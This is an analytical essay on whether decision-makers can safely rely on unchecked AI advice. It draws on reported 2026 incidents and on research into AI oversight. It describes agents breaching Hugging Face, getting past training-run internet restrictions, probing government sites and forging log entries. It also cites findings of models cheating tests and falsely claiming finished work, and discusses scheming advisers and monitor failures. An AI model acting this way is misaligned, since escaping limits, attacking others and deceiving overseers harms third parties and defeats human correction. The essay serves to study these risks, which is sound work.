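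The contrast with July may be partly due to how the trouble surfaced. The agents had overloaded OpenAI's own software store until it failed, which forced someone to investigate. An intrusion into another organisation's website need not disrupt anything at OpenAI, so the company may find it only by searching old records. thezvi's *What Also Happened* relays reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were between them examining tens of thousands of possible incidents, and that OpenAI's agents had meddled with American government websites over the summer without the company's knowledge. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by 25 September.

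The third response was much faster. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). By 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. All four stages, including disclosure, took place within five days. thezvi criticises OpenAI for releasing such news on Friday afternoons but agrees that it now responds "much faster".

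Five days may be the wrong measure, though. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), connected the pause to the summer's incidents. If those incidents were the reason for it, the count should start weeks earlier. It is also unclear from the public dates how much of the five days OpenAI spent working out what had happened and how much it spent deciding what to do.

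A rule that OpenAI had adopted by late August may have contributed to the speed. When the most severe kind of alarm goes off, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the rule, a test continued while people were unsure about it. If the rule had been in force on 27 June, it would probably have halted ExploitGym two weeks before the break-in, provided somebody had classed that day's alarm as one of the most severe. The rule saves time without any AI advice, because nobody has to weigh the options before pausing.

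### Investigators who relied on AI

Both Hugging Face and the outside investigators used AI systems to read the logs. Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the analysis of malicious code. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

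According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf, quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), concluded that defenders need nearly state-of-the-art tools within hours or even minutes. Of the three cases, this one provides the strongest evidence that AI advice saves time when it matters, but nobody has measured how long the same staff would have needed without it. Wolf also has an interest in drawing this lesson, because his company promotes freely available models.

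The METR and Redwood investigators described their own use of AI in much more detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI models process).

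If each transcript had been only a million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or about 36 working years, to read them all. Three people working ten-hour days for six days could have read three or four between them. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had.

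The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check it but found both the records and the analysis hard to interpret, so they deferred substantially to the agents. They caught some errors only after a while. One agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

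The investigators also suspected that the analysis was too charitable. In one case, an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and an agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other attackers had approved the attacker's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have spotted any.

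Some of their findings were easier to check. To find out how complete their transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps. They also checked their reconstructed times against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. People can do checks of this size themselves, but checking the data doesn't show whether a summary of an agent's motives is fair.

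Investigators reading the records without AI could still have been deceived, since about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had forged. The forgeries they found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but a more successful one might leave no trace in the transcript. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors and written more useful reports. They still judged that AI had helped them understand the incident dramatically faster.

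### Which delays AI advice could have shortened

In the Hugging Face case, instant AI analysis after the alarm of 19 July would have helped OpenAI find the connection at most a day and a half sooner, which would still have been too late to prevent the break-in. It might have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems that Sunday afternoon, but the responders could have stopped the tests at once without knowing what the agents were doing.

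Advice could have made more difference on 27 June or 5 July. An AI system with access to all of OpenAI's incident reports might have told the leaders that colleagues had already seen a message board. A keyword search or a phone call could have done that too. It is uncertain whether an AI adviser would have recommended stopping the test. If it had read the June records as charitably as GPT-5.6 Sol read those from July, it might have reinforced the staff's mistake.

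An earlier alarm would have helped most. OpenAI had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this monitor on many training runs, but not on the tests in which the incident began. The company claims the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate somewhat overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using lessons from the incident.

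If the estimate is right, unaided people could have been fast enough. OpenAI's responders took about half a day to start removing the agents' access in July, and a day's warning would have been enough time for that. Speed would have mattered much more once the attack was under way. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours. A warning also has to lead to the right decision, and the one on 27 June did not.

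A company that forgoes AI advice could still use such an alarm, as long as its staff judge the flagged record for themselves. OpenAI also had plenty of time to reconsider its choice to leave the monitor off these tests. The social scientist Hannes Cools made a similar point to the Associated Press, calling OpenAI's choice to disable safeguards for the tests "a human decision".

The Medicare delay is a better case for AI help, because somebody had to find the intrusion among an enormous number of records. After the July incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to review millions of recorded runs, far more than its staff could read. A system that picks out suspicious runs is giving advice. People can check each run it picks by reading the relevant passage, but they cannot easily check the runs it passes over. OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days after learning of the access to tell the Australian government.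 Better analysis might have established the facts sooner, but OpenAI's managers still had to decide to tell the government.

### The slower clock of law

Legislation takes much longer than any of these responses did. New York's RAISE Act will require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Hugging Face break-in happened roughly halfway between the signing and the date the law takes effect.

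California moved a little faster on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

AI advice could help legislators draft and compare bills, but it would save only part of this time, because sponsors would still have to win votes and negotiate with a governor. In New York, the year between the law's signing and its effective date gives companies and the state time to prepare, and instant analysis would not shorten it unless legislators chose an earlier date.

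Once a reporting law applies, however, it can speed up disclosure in a way that advice cannot. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether and when to make an incident public. thezvi relays Mackenzie Arnold's objection that other reporting regimes don't leave this choice to the victim, whom a company could bribe or threaten, and that they allow at most 90 days. If a 72-hour deadline had covered the Medicare case, disclosure would have come within three days of OpenAI establishing what had happened, instead of 10 to 40 days. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident.

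## The argument that uncheckable advice adds risk rather than speed

The METR and Redwood investigators saved time on the Hugging Face break-in by accepting much of their AI agents' analysis unchecked. The argument for forgoing AI advice starts from the same trade-off, that advice saves time only if the decision-maker does not check it in full. Strategic advice about AI is among the hardest kinds to check. Unchecked advice can fail through error, flattery or misdirection, and misdirection recurs in every decision that relies on the same system. An executive who follows such advice to meet a deadline gets an answer sooner without being able to tell whether it is good.

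Even if all of this is true, she may do better with the advice than without it, because her own hurried decision can also be wrong. Which is better depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well, most importantly the chance that the advice misdirects her.

### Why checking is slow

A fluent argument can look just as plausible when it is wrong, so a reader must reconstruct its reasoning to know whether it holds. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) describes this problem in scientific work. A writer structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to rebuild it. With AI systems, writing an argument takes very little effort, but the effort of rebuilding it has not fallen nearly as much.

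*VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating articles that contain misinformation with the cost of fact-checking them. An article by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to generate and 17.9 cents to fact-check, 13 times as much. For two cheaper models, the ratio was over 100. These ratios compare money rather than time, and the fact-checker was an AI agent that spent most of its budget on web searches, so we can't use them to estimate how long a board would need. But the claims in these articles can be looked up, which should make them among the easier claims to check.

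An executive can look up very little of what a strategic adviser tells her. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) classifies tasks by how new they are and how far a machine can check the result. An agent can fix a routine bug alone, and with a good set of tests it can correct its own attempts at a new algorithm. Frontier research and product strategy are both new and hard to verify, so a person has to specify the goal and judge the result. The decision whether to keep training a model that may be deceiving its testers is also new and hard to verify, because the company cannot both continue and stop the training to compare the outcomes.

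The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect growing pressure to skip checking. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. As the gap between these costs widens, a firm gains by using work that nobody has verified, and other people bear much of the risk.

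Some advice is still quick to check. If an AI system tells the executive that a log entry from last Tuesday contradicts her safety team's summary, she can open the log. But if it tells her to pause for 90 days, that advice depends on guesses about her rivals, her board and the model, and she would have to think through each one.

### Error, flattery and misdirection

An adviser can make an honest error, such as overestimating a rival's lead because the public evidence is thin, but errors that come from flattery depend on the listener. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith imagines a company that asks its AI for a plan to build human-level AI. The plan plays to the flaws in the company's understanding of the technology, and it fails. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, describes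 current models as "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

An AI adviser can misdirect people without being disloyal to them. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that AI advisers will help people avoid catastrophe, but warns that the companies building them have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risk. An AI system might also tilt its advice towards a hidden objective of its own, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Researchers call the covert pursuit of such an objective "scheming".

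A tilt in a system's advice pushes each decision the same way, so the resulting errors don't partly cancel out over many decisions as honest errors do. If one system advises the executive on the training run, the safety budget and her reply to a regulator, she may err in the same direction on all three, and rivals who consult the same system will then err in that direction too.

Goldhaber sees an advantage in this uniformity. He argues that if AI advisers were trustworthy and reasoned alike, people and governments everywhere would reach the same view of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, would know that others had reached it too, and could agree on a response. But a shared bias would spread in the same way, and Goldhaber concedes that it might be too hard to establish whether the advice is wise.

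### Judging the answer or judging its source

People often trust a claim without checking it themselves. Carlsmith explains how by distinguishing between judging a piece of work by its content, which he calls output-focused evaluation, and judging it by the process that produced it. A physicist can find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through its claims. Everyone else looks at the professors' reputation and the peer review.

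Most judgements mix the two. A detective might believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent so much consistent detail. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily, so the same alibi would prove nothing. A manager's code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the review is good enough only if the manager has separate reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any.

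An executive who lacks the time to check AI advice has to rely on what she knows about the process that produced it. Interpretability tools could provide some of that knowledge, but her company does not yet have good enough ones. The rest comes from how the system behaves on tasks that people can check. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two levels. They can train a system on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three.

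This inference can fail even if the system is not scheming. Suppose training has taught it to produce whatever its human judges approve of. It will give correct answers to problems the judges can mark, but on other problems they approve of whatever convinces them, so it will give convincing answers, which may be wrong. Its results on levels one and two would look identical to those of a system that aims to be correct. A scheming system could also behave well wherever it expects someone to check, and Carlsmith accepts that the method does not work on schemers.

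Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof will settle it in time. His examples include philosophy, futurism and the design of overall safety strategies. People persistently disagree about these subjects, so human approval is a poor guide to quality. He is less worried about some other uses of AI, such as forecasting. Anyone can check a system's past forecasts against events, which gives good evidence about its forecasting process, although the executive must decide before she knows whether this week's forecast is right.

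Carlsmith still thinks people should use AI. He wants AI systems to do large amounts of research that people can test, partly to find better ways of evaluating research that they can't.

### Errors that survive review

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a more pessimistic analysis. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. It argues that even if the agents are not scheming, the plan could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

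In this argument, the risk comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can tell whether the answer is right even if they can't define a bus precisely. Deciding what an honesty test shows about a model's behaviour after release is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

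Combining evidence is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming. Suppose, using invented figures, that each paper has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten miss the scheming if the theory is false. Then the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. An executive who treats the papers as ten separate confirmations will be far too confident, even if each paper is sound when taken alone.

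Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to spot, mainly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. In time, agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

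Science usually recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. A company may not get a second attempt at a safety assessment, because if it wrongly judges a model safe, it may release the model before anyone finds the mistake.

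The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it does not estimate how many errors get past reviewers. It concludes that agents need training methods that make them reliable on such tasks, and that the main candidates all have unsolved problems. It is still directly relevant to the executive's decision, because whether her newest model deceives its testers is one of the questions Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to supervise.

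### How much misdirection is too much

In an example with invented figures, the executive's team would need 20 days to analyse her question unaided. An AI system can recommend a course of action within hours, but fully checking the recommendation would take 15 days. She must decide within 10 days. Fully checked advice would arrive five days sooner than the unaided analysis, but still five days late. She must therefore choose between a rushed decision of her own and advice that nobody has fully checked.

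Let an ordinary wrong decision cost 1. Her rushed decision is wrong 30% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.3. Honest advice is wrong 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.1. Misdirection costs 5, because it pushes her towards an outcome that serves some other end, whereas an honest error may turn out to be fairly harmless. If *p* is the chance that the advice is misdirection, the expected loss from following it is

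(1 − *p*) × 0.1 + *p* × 5 = 0.1 + 4.9*p*.

This is less than 0.3 only if 4.9*p* is less than 0.2, so *p* must be below 0.041. She should follow the unchecked advice only if the chance of misdirection is below about 4%.

More generally, if her rushed decisions are wrong with probability *h*, honest advice is wrong with probability *a*, and misdirection costs *m*, the threshold is

*p*\* = (*h* − *a*)/(*m* − *a*).

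The table shows how it moves while honest advice stays wrong 10% of the time.

| Rushed human decision is wrong | Misdirection costs 2 | Misdirection costs 5 | Misdirection costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the time | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 30% of the time | 10.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% of the time | 21.1% | 8.2% | 2.0% |

People should accept a higher risk of misdirection the worse they are at deciding in a hurry, and a lower risk the more harm misdirection can do. For an irreversible decision, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), 5 is probably too low a value for that harm.

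Flattery lowers the threshold by making the advice less accurate. If the system mostly restates the executive's first impression in better prose, its advice is wrong about as often as she is. When its error rate reaches 30%, the threshold falls to zero, and she gains nothing by asking even if she is sure there is no misdirection.

However, even a partial check could help. Suppose her team spends most of the ten days on one that catches half of all misdirection. When it finds any, she decides for herself in the little time left and is wrong 40% of the time. Her average loss from misdirection then falls from 5 to 2.7, and the threshold rises to 7.7%. This estimate leaves out false alarms and assumes that hurried reviewers can catch half of all misdirection.

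The threshold can change when she faces repeated decisions. Over ten similar decisions, she would lose 3 by deciding in a rush, 1 by following honest advice and 50 by following a system that misdirects her every time, so the threshold stays at 4%. But if tilted decisions make one another worse, for instance because an early one weakens the monitoring that would have exposed the later ones, the loss from misdirection might be 200, and the threshold drops to 1%. If instead she discovers the tilt after three decisions and goes back to deciding for herself, she loses about 17, and the threshold rises to 12%. Early discovery would therefore greatly reduce her losses, but it is unlikely when she can't check the advice.

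Nobody knows *p* for a current system to within a few percentage points. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. Reassuringly, they found no confirmed case, but those models date from late 2025, and sabotaged code is easier to confirm than slanted advice. Bowkis and colleagues cite less reassuring figures from the developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and this behavior looks more like covering up failure than pursuing a plan, but an executive who relies on an analysis the system never finished is still badly served.

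Her newest model is the most convenient adviser, but also the one she has most reason to doubt. If she thinks there is even a 10% chance that it deceives its testers, and a deceptive model would slant its advice about its own training, the risk is well above the 4% threshold and she should not ask it. The risk from an older, better understood model might be below the threshold.

### Human experts are hard to check too

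Leaders routinely follow experts whose work they can't verify. A health minister will close schools on an epidemiologist's advice without rebuilding the model behind it. If that is reasonable, it may seem unfair to demand more of an AI system.

The minister has no evidence about the equations, but she does have evidence about the epidemiologist. She knows where he trained, what his colleagues think of him, who pays him and what he would lose if he were caught lying. She can also ask someone who dislikes him. Carlsmith notes that researchers often have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that employers learn a good deal from giving a candidate a trial task because they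 know roughly how people's abilities and motives vary. They have much less experience of how AI systems vary, so they learn less from the same trial.

Human experts can be unreliable too. According to Transformer, a prominent 2006 paper on the cause of Alzheimer's disease contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory it supported guided the field for nearly 20 years. The executive's head of safety may also have a stake in her decision if his budget depends on it. She should ask him the same question she asks the machine, and he may fail the 4% test as well. But she can estimate his *p* with some confidence, and his biases don't affect the advice her rivals receive.

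Human advice can be cheaper than AI advice. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that when a task is critical, closely monitoring an AI system may cost more than the system saves. The system's remaining advantage is speed, which matters only if no suitable expert can answer in time.

### What a track record can prove

An AI system that has given good advice for a year probably deserves some trust on ordinary business decisions. But its successes will mostly be on questions whose answers somebody could check, so they support trusting its advice on similar questions. Extending that trust to questions nobody can check requires the same leap as going from level two to level three in Carlsmith's physics example.

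People could build a more relevant record by checking old strategic advice after the decisions have been made, when a 15-day check is no longer too slow. If about 75 fully checked cases showed no misdirection, they could be 95% confident that the rate of misdirection is below 4%. One team taking 15 days per case would need about three years to check that many. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 such cases. These figures assume that the system is equally likely to slant its advice in every case. If it does so only when the stakes are high enough, checking 300 ordinary cases would not show whether it slants its advice in a high-stakes one.

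Waiting to see how advice turns out is quicker, but not always safe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Releasing a model is the most direct way to learn whether it is safe to release. Safer tests, such as trials in a simulated company, give less evidence about what would happen in a real one.

A track record in giving advice also applies only to the model that built it. Anthropic issued its safety assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and two months is too short to find out whether strategic advice was good.

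### A second AI as checker

If people are too slow to check an AI system's advice, another AI system could do it in minutes. This helps to the extent that the two systems go wrong independently. Suppose the chance of misdirection is 8%, and a checker that doesn't share the adviser's flaws catches 90% of it. The chance that misdirection gets through is then 0.8%, well below the 4% threshold. Now suppose the checker has the same blind spot as the adviser in half the cases. It then catches only 45% of the misdirection, and the chance that some gets through is 4.4%. This is above the threshold, but the executive feels safer than she did before the check because two systems agreed.

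Catalini and colleagues predict this kind of false confidence when companies use AI to verify AI. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face investigation, when an agent asked to review a colleague's overly mild summary suggested it might be too harsh.

Researchers have proposed more careful arrangements, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge has to settle only the point that decides the dispute. Bowkis and colleagues say this works best when the answer follows from a chain of deductions. A strategic judgement combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, and experts still disagree on some of the smaller questions involved. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even after hearing AI systems debate it. A board judging a debate about deceptive models may be in much the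 same position.

A second AI is most useful when it objects. If it points out that the adviser misquoted a test result, the executive can look up the result without having to trust either system. If it finds nothing wrong, she has learned much less. She can improve her odds of catching an error by choosing a checker from a different developer, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

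### Greenblatt's conditions for safe deference

Greenblatt asks what would have to be true for people to hand almost all decisions about AI risk to AI systems and follow them without checking. He sets demanding conditions:

- The systems are not scheming.
- They do their honest best on long, open-ended work that nobody can check, and they are good at it.
- They reason well where feedback is poor. They know how uncertain they are, keep an open mind and don't argue towards a conclusion they would like.
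- Tests of all this are not misleading. The systems don't behave well merely because they recognise a test, and nobody has tampered with their training or can hijack them later.

The systems would have to stay this way through the equivalent of many years of human work. An executive who wants advice on one question and still makes the decision herself needs less than that. But she too needs a system that is honest and competent on questions where she can't tell whether it is.

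These conditions might be met. Greenblatt would be satisfied with the judgement of thoughtful safety researchers, even though they disagree sharply with one another, and doesn't require superhuman wisdom. He also suggests ways to test for this judgement. Developers could withhold some research from a system's training and see whether it can reproduce the findings. They could also deliberately train a system under weak supervision, judge it under strong supervision, and measure how far its work falls short. Repeating this at several levels would give some idea of how a system behaves when its tasks go beyond what anyone can supervise.

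Nobody can yet say whether an AI system is trustworthy enough to do safety research independently. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for this and no agreement on what would be good enough. Greenblatt himself doesn't expect such tests to provide high assurance.

He still believes that if nobody can gain more time, deferring to AI systems in a rush is probably the best option left, partly because he expects refusal to become uncompetitive. Like the break-even sum, his argument weighs error rates, and it assumes a very high one for unaided humans. He also allows for a middle course, in which people keep the strategic decisions for a while and leave other work to AI systems whose strategic judgement they can't yet test. Tomašev and colleagues propose, more strictly, that people break a task into parts and delegate only those whose results someone can verify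 precisely.

The executive could reasonably follow the system's advice without checking it if a developer had done the testing before her deadline arose. She can't do that testing within her ten days. Greenblatt expects that even trying to fit it into a few months would be "a huge mess".

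## What experiments show about people who use AI advice

In experiments, people often miss errors in AI advice, so an executive who has no time to check the advice fully may not notice when it is badly wrong. Yet in several of these experiments, people did better with fallible advice than with none. The experiments mostly used puzzles, medical cases and code, where somebody knows the right answer or can see later whether the work was sound.

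### Wrong answers under a deadline

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people immediately say ten. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way.

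In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. Access also raised confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

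The 80% figure overstates over-reliance. Unaided participants got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who accepted the chatbot's incorrect answers would have made the same errors alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm.

The second experiment tested time pressure. About half of its 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. Participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle but one, which measured how well they did alone. The table compares results on that puzzle with those of frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

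| Share of puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit made people's own thinking worse, but it did not make them more likely to accept wrong answers from the chatbot. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

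These figures suggest how often advice has to be wrong before people do better without it. If a share *q* of the chatbot's answers is wrong, frequent users with no time limit solve 80.0 − 59.6*q* per cent of the puzzles. This matches the 46.9% that people solve unaided when *q* is about 0.56. With a 30-second limit, the break-even share is about 0.65. People in a hurry can therefore benefit from advice that is wrong more often, because they are less accurate on their own. The calculation is rough, since frequent users chose to rely on the chatbot and may differ from the other participants. It also counts every mistake equally, whereas in the executive's break-even example misdirection did far more harm than an ordinary error.

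In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they asked the chatbot for advice and it was wrong, they rejected the advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

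Doctors resemble the executive more closely, because they are experts who weigh several explanations and are responsible for the result. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per patient, and these included the right one in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

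When doctors could see the assistant's suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time. The assistant also produced suggestions during the unaided consultations, where doctors couldn't see them, and the doctors' first diagnosis matched its errors in 38.8% of those cases. The 55.8% figure therefore overstates how much doctors relied on the assistant. The estimated effect of seeing a wrong suggestion is 17 percentage points, and with so few cases it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

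The doctors were more accurate with the assistant, but their consultations took 10.7% longer. The gain in accuracy may be smaller in practice. The unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, the cases were unusually hard, and one of the study's authors is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

An earlier experiment suggests that a good track record can make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which established the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell further, from 79.7% to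 19.8%. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so the drops include both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones.

The executive has more reason to worry about a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education: people defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to verify. The review also reports that showing people the system's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

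### Advice that people ignore

People can also do worse by disregarding good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. These losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, perhaps because people need to be better at a task than an AI to judge when to overrule it.

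A trial from the same year gives an example of such a loss. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those with only the usual resources scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, yet physicians who had it benefited very little. They averaged 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. That model is now old, and the doctors in the 2026 simulation gained much more from theirs, but those doctors had no reference works to consult when they worked without it.

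Evidence from real clinics is also mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' information before they see a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but couldn't reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received its reports from those of doctors who hadn't. This is evidence against widespread over-reliance in that setting. But if the chatbot didn't visibly change the doctors' diagnoses or treatment plans, it probably didn't improve them much either.

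AI advice also seems to have little influence on scientists who review papers. The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. People may underreport how much advice influences them.

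People who ignored AI reviews would miss correct criticisms that human reviewers hadn't raised. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An executive who already has human advisers can therefore learn a good deal from one AI adviser, but a second will add less.

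### When reviewers can't keep up

If checking is the slow part of AI-assisted work, the delay should be visible in software development, where colleagues normally review each proposed change (a "pull request") before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

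The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The number of developers also rose, so total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left each with about twice as much to review.

The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, so the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The number on which a human commented also rose, from about 39 to 65, but fell as a share of all pull requests from about 39% to 21%.

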